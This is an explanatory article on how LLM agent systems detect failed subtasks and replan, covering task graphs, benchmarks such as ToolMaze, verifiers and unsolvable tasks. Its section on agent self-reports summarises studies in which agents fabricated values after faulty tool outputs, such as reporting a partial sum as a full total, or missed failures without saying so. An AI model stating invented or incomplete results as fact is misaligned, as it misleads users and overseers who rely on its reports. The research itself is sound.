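# Replanning after subtask failure in LLM agent workflows

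## Task graphs and the agents that run them

Replanning means changing a plan after part of it has run. In an LLM agent system, large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, work through a request by calling tools such as a web browser or an email client. An agent is a model together with its instruction and the tools it may call. Many requests are too long for one agent to handle in a single pass, so the system splits them into subtasks and gives each one to an agent or tool. When a subtask fails, the system has to decide what to do with the rest of the plan.

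A user might ask for a table of three suppliers' prices, in one currency, sent by email. A system might split that request into eight subtasks.

| Subtask | Work | Needs the output of |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | List the three suppliers, A, B and C | nothing |
| S2 | Fetch A's price | S1 |
| S3 | Fetch B's price | S1 |
| S4 | Fetch C's price | S1 |
| S5 | Fetch an exchange rate | nothing |
| S6 | Convert the prices | S2, S3, S4, S5 |
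| S7 | Write the table | S6 |
| S8 | Email the table | S7 |

A subtask is one unit of work with stated inputs and an expected output. Draw an arrow from each subtask to every subtask that needs its output, and the drawing is a task graph. The arrows have a direction because S6 uses the exchange rate, while S5 has no use for the converted prices. They also never form a loop. If S6 needed the finished table and S7 needed the converted prices, each would wait for the other and neither would start. Mathematicians call such a graph a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, and the absence of loops guarantees at least one order in which every subtask comes after everything it needs. (Counting from S1 to S8 gives one such order. There are others, since S5 can go anywhere before S6.)

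Papers differ slightly on what an arrow between two subtasks means. In *Atomic Task Graph* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it means that the first subtask's output forms part of the second's input. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026), it means only that the second subtask cannot begin until the first is complete. The first meaning is more useful after a failure because it identifies the missing input as well as the subtask that has to wait.

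### When a subtask may run

Mieczkowski and colleagues call the set of subtasks that could start right now the frontier:

F = { v : status(v) = pending, and status(u) = done for every arrow u → v }

At the start of the supplier report, the frontier is {S1, S5}. When S1 finishes, S2, S3 and S4 join the frontier, and three browsing agents can work on them in parallel. S6 joins only when all four of its inputs exist. The size of the frontier is the number of agents that could usefully work at that moment. LATTE, the system Mieczkowski and colleagues built, dispatches that many workers, or all of its workers if it has fewer.

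A subtask is *waiting* while an output it needs does not exist, *ready* once it is on the frontier, and *running* while an agent works on it. It ends up *completed* or *failed*, or *abandoned* if the planner gives up on it. Real systems define these statuses differently. LATTE uses pending, assigned, in progress, done and verified. It has no status for failure, but if a worker stalls, the lead agent can return the subtask to pending for another worker to pick up. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replans with untrusted agents. That system counts a subtask as completed whenever no failure condition reaches the orchestrator, which does not assess the output itself. A completed subtask can therefore have incorrect output, and a wrong price for supplier A would pass into S6 unchecked.

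The planner, usually an LLM, writes and revises the task graph. The orchestrator dispatches ready subtasks, stores their outputs and tracks their statuses. One model may do both jobs, and ordinary code can do much of the orchestrator's work. The mathematical research system in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) tracks statuses in a ledger that records an ID, task, owner and status for each entry. The ledger is stored outside the models' conversation because models lose track of such details in long contexts.

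Kaer's orchestrator sends the agent for each subtask an instruction, a set of permitted capabilities and the stored outputs it needs. For S4, these would be an instruction to find C's price, permission to browse the web, and the supplier list from S1. The agent receives neither the user's request nor the plan. LATTE similarly limits the information its workers receive, and its lead agent reads the graph and the workers' messages but not their full working. This keeps every model's context short, but it also divides the information needed for a repair. The agent on S4 can inspect the login page but has no record of S6, while the planner has S6 in its graph and at best a short report about the page.

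### Supplier C demands a login

Suppose S1, S2, S3 and S5 have completed, but S4 fails because supplier C's site requires a password. S6, S7 and S8 are still waiting, and S6 will wait forever because nothing else in the plan can supply C's price. The frontier is empty, no agent is running, and the user has no table. The system must now make four decisions.

Replanning here means working out whether S4 has failed, whether it can still be solved, what else the failure affects, and what to change. The failure looks obvious in this case, but an agent that copied an unrelated number off the login page would return a well-formed but wrong price, and only a check on the output would catch it. Retrying will not get past the login; Mallick and colleagues group login walls with paywalls and refused credentials, as refusals that a retry does not clear. There may still be another way to get the price,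 such as a public catalogue or a password from the user. The failure affects S6, S7 and S8, which the arrows from S4 lead to, but the prices of A and B and the exchange rate are still valid. The cause could also be an earlier subtask, if S1 listed the wrong site for C. The planner could give S4 a different source, add a subtask that asks the user for a password, drop C and tell the user so, or write a new plan for everything that remains.

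The survey *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes verification, which checks results; recovery, which repairs whatever caused the problem; and replanning, which revises the remaining steps when a prerequisite or condition has changed. This is a narrow sense of replanning. The wider sense covers any change to a plan during execution, including both repair, which edits part of the task graph and keeps the rest, and full replanning, which plans the remaining work from scratch. The survey also gives a caution that applies to S8. If the orchestrator cannot tell whether the email was sent, an agent has to inspect the current state before trying again, because another attempt may send a second email.

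### Robots that replanned

*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) points out that replanning is about as old as automated planning. Its early example is a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, controlled by two programs described in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). STRIPS wrote the plan, a sequence of actions such as pushing a box through a doorway, and PLANEX supervised its execution. Each action came with the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts it would make true or false.

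For every position in the plan, PLANEX had a "kernel", the set of facts that must hold for the actions from that position onward to run and reach the goal. Before each step, it tested the kernels, starting with the last. If the last one held, the task was over. Otherwise, PLANEX ran the action belonging to the latest kernel that held. It therefore skipped steps that had become unnecessary and repeated steps that had not worked. It called STRIPS for a new plan only if no kernel held. Fikes and colleagues had considered writing a new plan after every step, but rejected this as too inefficient.

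*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces an anticipated run in which the robot must push three boxes together. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into an obstacle missing from its map, so PLANEX repeats the step. A camera picture then shows that the first box is already beside the second, so PLANEX skips the push. The door to the third box turns out to be closed, and no kernel holds any longer, so STRIPS finds a detour. The detour goes through another room and rejoins the old plan just before its final step.

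PLANEX could do this because STRIPS listed what should be true after each action. An instruction like "fetch C's price" comes with no such list. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) proposes using classical planners to direct LLM agents. It treats the missing list as a central difficulty because the planner relies on agents to report the state of the world, and they can report it wrongly. The paper assumes that agents will eventually fail and suggests that the planner avoid dead ends from the start.

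Talamadupula and colleagues also defined replanning in general terms. A plan Π solves a problem P = ⟨I, G⟩, with initial state I and goal G. When the world changes, the problem becomes P′ = ⟨I′, G′⟩. Replanning is the search for a new plan Π′ that solves P′ subject to constraints that the old plan imposes. Without constraints, the system plans from scratch. In the supplier report, I′ includes a login page, G′ equals G as long as the user still wants all three prices, and the constraints might require keeping the four completed outputs. Researchers study how much of an old plan should survive under the name "plan stability".

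### Three LLM systems from 2023 and 2024

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) applied the task graph to tool calls. Its system, LLMCompiler, has an LLM planner that writes all the calls at once, with a placeholder wherever a call needs an earlier result. A fetching unit, which needs no model of its own, replaces the placeholders as results arrive and passes calls that are ready to an executor, which runs them in parallel. If the results do not fulfill the request, they go back to the planner, which writes a new graph.

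Kim and colleagues tested that loop on 100 instances of the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four given numbers using basic arithmetic. With GPT-4, LLMCompiler solved about 75%, against 74% for the sequential search method it adapted, and ran nearly three times as fast. The planner replans in this test because each round of the search depends on the last one, not because a subtask failed, so the result is much better evidence about the overhead of rebuilding a graph than about recovering from something like S4.

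In *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), an executor model first attempts the whole task and reports whether it succeeded. If it reports failure, a planner model splits the task into a few steps, typically three to five, joined by AND (all must succeed, in order) or OR (any one will do). The system repeats this process for each step, down to a fixed depth. With GPT-3.5, ADaPT completed 52% of the tasks in a crafting game, against 27% for a system that planned once and never revised. On a simulated shopping site, the figures were 44% and 17%.

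These gains come from splitting subtasks that were too big for the executor. S4 instead needs a password, which splitting can't provide, though an OR split would suit it if C's price also appears in a public catalogue. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) also objects that ADaPT offers only limited support for complex dependencies. For instance, an AND/OR tree has no natural way to represent the arrow from S5 into S6 except by putting the two in sequence.

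Magentic-One, from Microsoft, replans when the team as a whole stops making progress. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, gave one agent, the Orchestrator, charge of four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator works in two loops. In the outer loop it fills in a task ledger: facts it has, facts to look up, facts to derive, educated guesses, and a plan in ordinary prose. In the inner loop it fills in a progress ledger at every step by answering five questions:

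- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

A counter goes up whenever the Orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress. When the counter passes a threshold (two in the experiments), the Orchestrator leaves the inner loop, reflects on what may have gone wrong, updates the task ledger and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts, so the prices of A and B must be in the ledger to be available in the next round.

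In the supplier report, the browsing agent would hit C's login page a few times before the counter triggered a new plan. The mechanism needs no task graph or list of failure types, so it is easy to apply to almost any request. But agents don't have to follow the plan, and it doesn't record dependencies, so the Orchestrator has to infer again from the ledger and the conversation that the table depends on C's price but the exchange rate doesn't.

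### What changed in 2026

Many systems still don't use a task graph. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 run a plain loop, in which one model reads a growing transcript and picks the next step. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), when an orchestrator judges dependencies as it goes and the task fails, someone has to reconstruct the whole reasoning trace to learn whether the fault was in how the task was split, a worker or a handoff.

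The newer graph-based systems use the graph as a working record and update it during the run. Zhang and colleagues' system stores the input, output, status and error messages of every node. After a failure, it reworks only the affected region and freezes the rest. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, it scored 63.65 out of 100 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The best rival method on the same model, which also plans over a graph, scored 21.17. The planner in *HTN-Orchestrate* expands a task only once the results it depends on have arrived. Kaer's planner can replace pending subtasks but cannot change completed ones or their outputs, and it must build every change from a fixed set of permitted edits, called repair operators.

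The best direct evidence for a revisable graph comes from Mieczkowski and colleagues, who compared LATTE with a version whose graph was frozen after the planning stage. Averaged over three kinds of programming and data work, accuracy was 80% with the revisable graph and 58% with the frozen one. On debugging, the scores were 100% and 44%. Both versions scored 40% on a library-writing task where the agents knew every required function in advance, which makes sense because a plan that is right at the start gains little from revision. But the most common edit in LATTE was adding newly discovered work, and the lead agent took a subtask back from a slow worker in only 36% of trials. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from recovering from failures and how much came from noticing work that the first plan had missed.

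Wei prefers a less flexible design, in which a plan stays fixed until the planner issues a new version. After a failure, the system must first retry, then try a local patch, before it may replan in full. This is meant to bound recovery and keep a clear record of which plan governed each action. Wei reports no experiments. LATTE's result does not count against the design, because the frozen graph in that comparison could never be replaced with a new version.

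## How a failed subtask is detected

The agent on S4 can report an error when it encounters Supplier C's login page, but a wrong price in the right format gives it no sign that anything failed.

An explicit failure comes with a signal that ordinary software can read, such as an error code, while an implicit failure returns output in the expected format with the wrong content. A transient failure may disappear on a retry, while a permanent one will not. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines these two distinctions into four kinds of failure, which form the basis of its ToolMaze benchmark for agents whose tools break. All four can occur in the supplier report.

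| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | B's site returns "503 Service Unavailable". The agent should wait a little and fetch the page again. | C's site requires a login. The agent should stop retrying, and the system should find another source or tell the user that the price is missing. |
| Implicit | The exchange-rate service returns a negative rate once. A check should catch the impossible value, and the agent should ask again. | A's page shows the price of a different product on every visit. A check should catch the mismatch, and the system should use another source or report the gap. |

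A negative rate does not indicate whether the next call will go better, so retrying after an implicit failure also tests whether the failure is permanent.

Some errors don't fit this scheme well. Suppose the agent on S5 asks for the rate from "EURO" and the service returns an error saying that a three-letter code is required. The call will fail every time until the agent corrects the code. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) defines a separate class for these fixable errors and another for ambiguous errors, such as a missing file, where the right response depends on the context.

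### ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues wrote 270 simulated tools modelled on real services, such as weather lookups, currency converters and flight bookings, and used language models to assemble them into 400 tasks. Each task is a graph of tool calls with a matching request in everyday language. It comes in five versions, one with working tools and one for each kind of failure, which makes 2,000 instances. The tasks divide equally among four graph shapes:

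- C1 is a single chain of five to seven calls, with no alternative to any of them.
- C2 has at least one tool that the agent can replace with another tool or with a short series of tools.
- C3 has a series of tools that the agent can replace with a different series.
- C4 is longer, at 11 calls on average, and contains several of these choices.

S4 resembles a C1 task if C's site is the only source for the price, and a C2 task if a public catalogue also lists the price.

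The benchmark sets in advance which tool fails and what it returns, so every model faces the same fault. When several tools can do the same job, the first one the agent calls fails and the others keep working, so an agent can't avoid the fault by chance.

Zhu and colleagues measured recovery separately from task success:

recovery rate = (runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered) / (runs in which the agent met the fault)

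An agent recovers by retrying a transient fault, by taking an alternative path, or by stopping when no path remains. It may recover and still fail the task for some other reason. The second measure, recovery cost, penalises wasted calls. For a run that met the fault,

cost = 1 − s × c\* / max(c, c\*)

where c is the number of tool calls from the first faulty response to the end, c\* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and s is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose B's site returns a 503 when everything else up to S5 is done. The shortest recovery is four calls: fetch the page again, convert, write the table, send it. An agent that takes eight calls has a cost of 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, and an agent that never sends the table has a cost of 1.

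A run that never reaches the fault counts as a cost of zero, which lowers the average and can make a weak model look efficient. On C2 tasks with implicit transient faults and no warning in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B completed 8% at a mean cost of 0.53, while GLM-5.1 completed 17% at a mean cost of 0.79. Their recovery rates imply that Qwen reached the fault in only 61 of its 100 runs, compared with 95 for GLM.

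With a prompt that warned of faults, the nine models tested recovered from an average of 81.4% of explicit transient faults but only 38.1% of explicit permanent ones. When the faults were implicit, recovery fell by 53.8 percentage points for transient faults and 20.5 for permanent ones, to about 28% and 18%. Recovery from permanent faults was already so low that it had less room to fall, so the smaller drop does not mean that agents are better at spotting permanent corruption.

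These figures probably overstate how well agents catch implicit failures in real work. Zhu and colleagues wanted every corrupted output to be detectable without outside information, so they told the model that generated the corruptions to make them obvious to a human or an AI. Examples include a negative price, Tokyo's weather in answer to a question about Beijing, and a count of ten items above a list of two. A supplier price that is off by 20% would be much harder to spot.

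Warning the agent about tool failures made a large difference to some models. The standard prompt told the agent to complete every subtask and did not mention failures. The other version warned that tools may fail or return unexpected data, asked the agent to consider whether each output was coherent, and told it to stop and report if no available tool could do a required step. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the warning raised task success on explicit transient faults from 49.0% to 75.5%, close to the 77.0% it scored when nothing failed. On implicit transient faults, success rose from 5.8% to only 27.8%.

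A C1 task with an explicit permanent fault has no alternative path, so the agent should stop and name the step that failed. With the standard prompt, the nine models succeeded in only 1% to 9% of these tasks. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 39%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 21% and Qwen3.5-35B 12%. The low initial rates are partly due to the instructions, since an agent told to complete everything has little reason to stop. Even so, these agents received an error message, which makes stopping much easier than having to prove for themselves that a step can't be solved.

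Zhu and colleagues also found that for each tenfold increase in a model's number of parameters, ordinary task success rose by 17.85 points but recovery rose by only 4.88. They compared six open-weight models from four developers, which differ in training as well as size, so the result does not establish a general law. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not among the six, recovered from 55% of implicit transient faults with the warning, while the best of the six recovered from 29%.

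Newer models have appeared since ToolMaze came out in June 2026. In the closest later test, *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7 models on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with implicit faults. Without help, these models completed 10.9% of the tasks. This suggests the problem persisted through at least one round of model releases, but neither this experiment nor the later ones below used the strongest models of late 2026 as agents.

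### Error codes and timeouts

Reading the error code takes the least compute of any way to detect a failure. ToolMaze treats codes such as 503 (service unavailable) and 429 (too many requests) as transient, and codes such as 403 (forbidden) and 410 (gone) as permanent. An orchestrator could apply such a list without calling a model.

The list misses implicit failures, because a tool that returns the wrong content usually also returns a success code. Panthi and Abdelfattah describe a production incident in which a tool passed on a cached error page as ordinary content, and the agent wrote a confident, fabricated analysis from it. Timeouts are also weak evidence of failure for subtasks such as S8. Woo and colleagues warn that a timeout alone does not establish that an action with side effects failed.

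Agents can also respond badly to an error they receive. When Woo and colleagues left a transient error in the tool's reply, where agents normally find it, five of the six open models they tested (7 to 35 billion parameters) repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Their remedy was to restate the error in a new message after the failed call, with a sentence saying whether to retry, correct the call or stop. On ToolMaze's explicit faults, this raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

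In that test, the software had to infer the type of error from its wording. Agents did better still when the program calling the tools supplied the exact type. An orchestrator that detects that S4 hit a login wall should therefore tell the model, so the model doesn't have to infer this from a raw error.

### The agent's own report

The orchestrator could instead rely on the agent to report failures. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents do so. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files and booking travel, in 1,920 trials. In most trials, Kraishan's software made one tool call go wrong. The call timed out, named a tool that had disappeared, failed because a parameter had a new name, or succeeded but returned an altered value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. A judge model then read the agent's next message and decided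 whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

Agents reported a problem after 91.3% of explicit errors and 58.8% of altered values. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because they also reported a problem after 26.8% of successful calls. They reported the three explicit errors at nearly the same rate, although each required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content a tool returns.

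Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and compared each final answer with the correct answer. Across 2,100 runs with faults, 45.6% of answers were correct and 37.1% were honest failures, in which the agent said that data was unavailable or gave no result. The other 17.3% were fabrications, meaning wrong or unsupported values that the agent stated as fact.

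The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool refused access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the revenue "across all rows", when the true total was 48,750. To test whether the returned content caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for a plain refusal.

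These agents misreported by mistake, but this detector would also miss deliberate misreporting. In the supplier report, the login page is the safer failure because an agent that receives a page listing only some of C's prices is more likely to return a wrong price.

The evidence conflicts on whether more reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But when Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families, the reasoning models noticed faults at a rate 9.3 points lower. Kaynar and colleagues kept the model the same when they removed written reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared separate variants. Kraishan also scored a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it in its message, in which case an orchestrator would miss it too.

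Instructions have also had mixed results. When Kraishan told one pair of models to check every result, their detection rate for altered values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues tried an instruction never to invent data, which lowered fabrication overall but not on partial data. ToolMaze's warning did help with implicit faults, perhaps because the corrupted outputs were obvious to an agent that checked them and the prompt described what to look for.

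Even a reliable report of a failure would not guarantee recovery. Kraishan found that agents that noticed a fault were more likely to reach the right end state than agents that missed the same type of fault. The link weakened and was no longer statistically significant after Kraishan also accounted for which model each agent used.

### A second model and the planner's tests

If the agent on S4 can't be trusted to spot a wrong price, another model could inspect its output, but that model often has no better access to the truth. Kaynar and colleagues first built a monitor that asked a stronger model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

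They then used ordinary code for most of the final check. The code looks for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none appear. It also recalculates sums, averages and counts. A model checks only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one asked, and the agent may revise a rejected answer once. This final check, combined with a model that supervised each step after an error, raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%.

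On partial data, however, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A sum over half the rows matches the rows the agent received. Also, the supervising model started only after an error appeared, and a shortened table produces no error.

The planner can write better checks because it has information about what the later subtasks need. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, a system built on this idea. Its planner writes the task graph and, for each subtask, names the expected outputs and adds tests, some as short Python programs and others as plain-language instructions for a verifier model. For S4, a Python test could require a positive number and a currency code, and a plain-language test could check whether the price belongs to the product the user named. The agent on S4 doesn't receive the user's request, so the tests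 give it the part it needs.

A subtask succeeds only if it passes every test. After a failure, the agent receives the reason and tries again, up to three attempts in all. If the last attempt fails, the planner reads the record of the run and writes a new plan, which starts from the beginning. The system stops after five rounds of planning.

One of the paper's examples is an olympiad problem that asks whether there is a number x that is never a solution of (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and the agent answered with both. A general-purpose verifier accepted this answer. But the numerator is also zero at x = −2, so −2 is a solution for every a. VeriMAP's planner had written a test that substituted each candidate into the original equation. The test rejected −2, and the agent answered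 2 on its next attempt.

Xu and colleagues compared these tests with that kind of general verifier, a model given tools and the subtask's instruction but no tests from the planner. The table shows each error as a share of all tasks. HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard are programming benchmarks, GSM8K and Olympiads are math benchmarks, and MultiHopRAG contains questions whose answers are spread over several articles.

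| Benchmark | Wrong but passed: general verifier | Wrong but passed: VeriMAP | Correct but rejected: general verifier | Correct but rejected: VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 13.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 18.6% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 71.6% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Olympiads | 65.4% | 55.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MultiHopRAG | 18.8% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 4.8% |

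The system with the general verifier solved 28.4% of the tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, and the verifier seems to have passed the wrong programs for all of the other 71.6%. That would explain why replanning didn't improve this system's score, since replanning starts only when a check fails. VeriMAP's score on the same benchmark rose from 31.1% to 40.5% with replanning.

Planner-written tests can also reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. On the programming benchmarks, they rejected correct answers on around a fifth of all tasks, which causes unnecessary retries and may trigger repairs to a plan that was working. On Olympiads, they passed at least four in five of the wrong answers. With GPT-4.1 as its planner, VeriMAP solved 41.2% of those problems, barely more than the 40.8% GPT-4.1 solved as a single agent with tools. With o3 as the planner, the margin was much larger, 68.4% against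 58.6%. A test is limited by how well the planner can specify a correct answer. In the supplier report, the planner doesn't have C's price in advance, so a plausible wrong number would pass the Python test.

### Checks before a step and comparison with earlier runs

The detectors described so far inspect output after a tool or agent returns it. PLANEX also tested conditions before each action, and for some subtasks this earlier check helps far more. The supplier email can't be taken back once sent, so a check on the table is most useful before S8 runs. A check before a step can't catch a failure during it, such as a robot dropping a cup, but the check before the next step may catch the consequences.

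PLANEX needed a list of conditions for every action. Yu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning*, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, replaced the list with a memory of situations in which the same subtask could go ahead. Before each subtask, their robot turns its camera and depth data into a scene graph, which records the objects in view, their states and their positions relative to each other. It then compares this graph with stored ones for the same subtask:

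S = (S_node + S_edge + S_struc) / 3

S_node measures how well the objects and their states match, S_edge measures the share of relations that match, and S_struc checks whether matching objects have similar numbers of connections. In the main experiments, the robot went ahead if any stored scene scored at least 0.85. Otherwise, a language model examined the scene. If the model judged it suitable, the robot stored the scene and continued. If not, the model explained the problem and a planner revised the remaining steps. For example, a robot about to put a mug in a coffee machine might find a cup already there. The extra object lowers the score, and the new plan takes the cup out first.

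On RoboFail, a set of 100 simulated household failures, this system completed 72.0% of tasks, compared with 67.8% for a system that checked after each subtask. On 150 further kitchen failures, the figures were 78.7% and 66.7%. This system was also faster on RoboFail, taking 111 seconds per task compared with 130. Only one of the two systems had a memory of earlier scenes, so the early check may not explain all of the improvement.

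In a separate test, Yu and colleagues reported that the comparison detected 94.0% of failures. Every scenario in that test contained a failure, so the figure doesn't show how often the comparison raises false alarms. A false alarm is a fairly minor problem here, because it leads to a model's check before any replanning. A mistaken approval could do more damage, because the bad scene would enter the memory and the robot could then accept similar scenes without the model's check.

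Software agents can learn from earlier runs in a similar way. Panthi and Abdelfattah extracted 15,041 rules from 400 ToolMaze workflows that had run without faults. For example, a field that was positive in every clean run must stay positive, which would catch a negative exchange rate. A tool that always repeated the name it received must keep doing so, which would catch a reply about supplier B to a question about supplier C. Extracting the rules took under two seconds and required no model calls.

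On the harder ToolMaze tasks, the rules flagged 79.6% of implicit faults and only 1.4% of sound results. Panthi and Abdelfattah never tested a workflow with rules drawn from that workflow, to keep the monitor from learning the answers. Detection fell to 46% when they injected faults modelled on real production incidents, many of which did not break any type of rule the monitor could learn. For the same reason, the monitor would probably miss a stale but plausible price for supplier A.

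When the monitor flags a result, it leaves the result in place and attaches a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools that could do the job. The agent then decides what to do. These notes raised completion on the 80 hard tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. Further tests showed that the list of tools produced the gain. Without the list, agents did no better than with no note. With the list, a general caution worked as well as an exact description of the fault.

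## When a subtask is unsolvable

A list of alternative tools helps only if one of them can complete the subtask. If supplier C keeps its prices behind a login and publishes them nowhere else, the agent on S4 can try every tool on the list and still have no price.

An unsolvable subtask is one that no available agent, tool or method can complete under the current constraints. (Many papers say "infeasible".) The constraints are part of the definition, so changing one of them can make the subtask solvable again. Suppose S4 comes with a web browser, no password and a limit of ten minutes. Any of these changes might rescue it:

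- a new tool, such as a search tool for a trade catalogue that lists C's prices
- a new permission, such as leave to use an account that the user's company already has with C
- a new input, such as a password from the user
- a larger budget, if C's public enquiry form brings a quotation within a day

Research on automated planning has a more exact version of this definition. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and G the set of goal states. The function γ gives the state each action leads to and is undefined where the action can't run. A task is solvable if some sequence of actions leads from s₀ to a state in G and each action can run when its turn comes.

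For S4, the tools and permissions determine A, and a password would be part of s₀. The definition leaves out the budget. If the shortest working sequence has L\* actions and the budget allows K, the subtask is solvable within budget only if L\* ≤ K.

### Four verdicts

An agent that gives up on S4 may report that the subtask is "impossible". The planner must determine which of four things this means, because each calls for a different response.

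| Verdict | What would establish it | How it could arise in S4 | What the planner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution exists | A proof, or a search that covers every possible sequence of actions | Every permitted source of C's price needs a password that nobody can supply | Change a constraint, or drop C and tell the user |
| None was found | A record of failed attempts | The agent tried C's site and two web searches | Try a different method or agent |
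| A needed capability is missing | A comparison of what the subtask requires with what the agent has | C's site asks for a password, and the agent has none | Ask for the missing item, or look for a substitute |
| The budget ran out | A spent limit | The agent used its last permitted call halfway through a catalogue | Extend the limit, or stop |

When agents report that a subtask is unsolvable, they usually only have evidence that their attempts failed. Suppose the subtask is to find a price that is available, and each attempt has a 20% chance of finding it. Five independent attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, because it's likely to repeat a similar search, so five failures are even weaker evidence that the price can't be found.

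Proving that no solution exists means ruling out every sequence of actions. In a small puzzle, a program can visit every state reachable from the start, and if none of them is a goal state, the puzzle has no solution. S4 takes place on the web, where nobody can list all the pages that might contain a price.

Language models are bad at recognising unsolvable tasks, even in puzzles where a proof is available. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in everyday language, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, and checked every answer against a hidden formal model. Ten of the tasks had no solution, typically because of one small change to a solvable task, such as removing the only truck in a delivery task's destination city. Four models attempted each task with nine prompting methods and agent designs. In the 360 runs on the unsolvable tasks, the models recognised that there was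 no solution only 32 times, and 13 of those were on a single task in which a robot could never pick up a ball.

The models also declared a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 runs. They were right 32 of the 33 times they said "unsolvable", but they rarely said it. The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. None of these reasons at length before answering, so the low detection rate may not carry over to the models of late 2026.

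A missing capability is easier to establish, because the agent can often name the missing item. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, distinguish three gaps that should make an agent pause before its next tool call:

- In a specification gap, the call lacks a required input, and the agent should ask for that input.
- In an authority gap, the call would commit the user to something without explicit approval, and the agent should ask for approval.
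- In a verification gap, the agent can't confirm the current state. It should make one limited check, then hand the problem over if the check settles nothing.

The missing password in S4 is a specification gap. If the agent found a saved company password but didn't have permission to use it, that would be an authority gap. In both cases, pausing to ask blocks one call and leaves the subtask open, which is more useful to a planner than a report of failure. A missing capability shows that the subtask is unsolvable only if nothing else can replace it.

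### What a formal solver can prove

If someone has written the constraints in a formal language, a solver can settle whether they conflict. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes statements about logic and numbers and looks for values that make them all true. It either finds such values or proves that there are none. For S4, the statements might be:

1. The report needs C's price.
2. C's price appears only on C's site.
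3. C's site opens only with a password.
4. No password is available.

These four statements can't all be true, but any three of them can. They form a minimal conflict, so every repair the planner considers must give up at least one of them. Asking the user for a password would change the fourth, and dropping C from the report would change the first.

But if any of the statements is false, the proof doesn't show that S4 is unsolvable. Suppose a public catalogue also lists C's price, so the second statement is false. The solver will still correctly prove that the four statements conflict, but S4 will be solvable. Many SMT planners also consider only plans up to a fixed length, so their proofs don't rule out a longer plan.

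*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes an assistant built around such a solver for a modular production system in the authors' laboratory. A database records what each machine can do, with its inputs and limits. The user states a goal in ordinary language and confirms the assistant's reading of it, and software turns the goal and the database into an SMT problem. If the solver finds a plan, a language model explains it. If the solver returns a conflict, a model identifies the cause and proposes a change. If the user approves the change, another agent applies it and the solver runs again.

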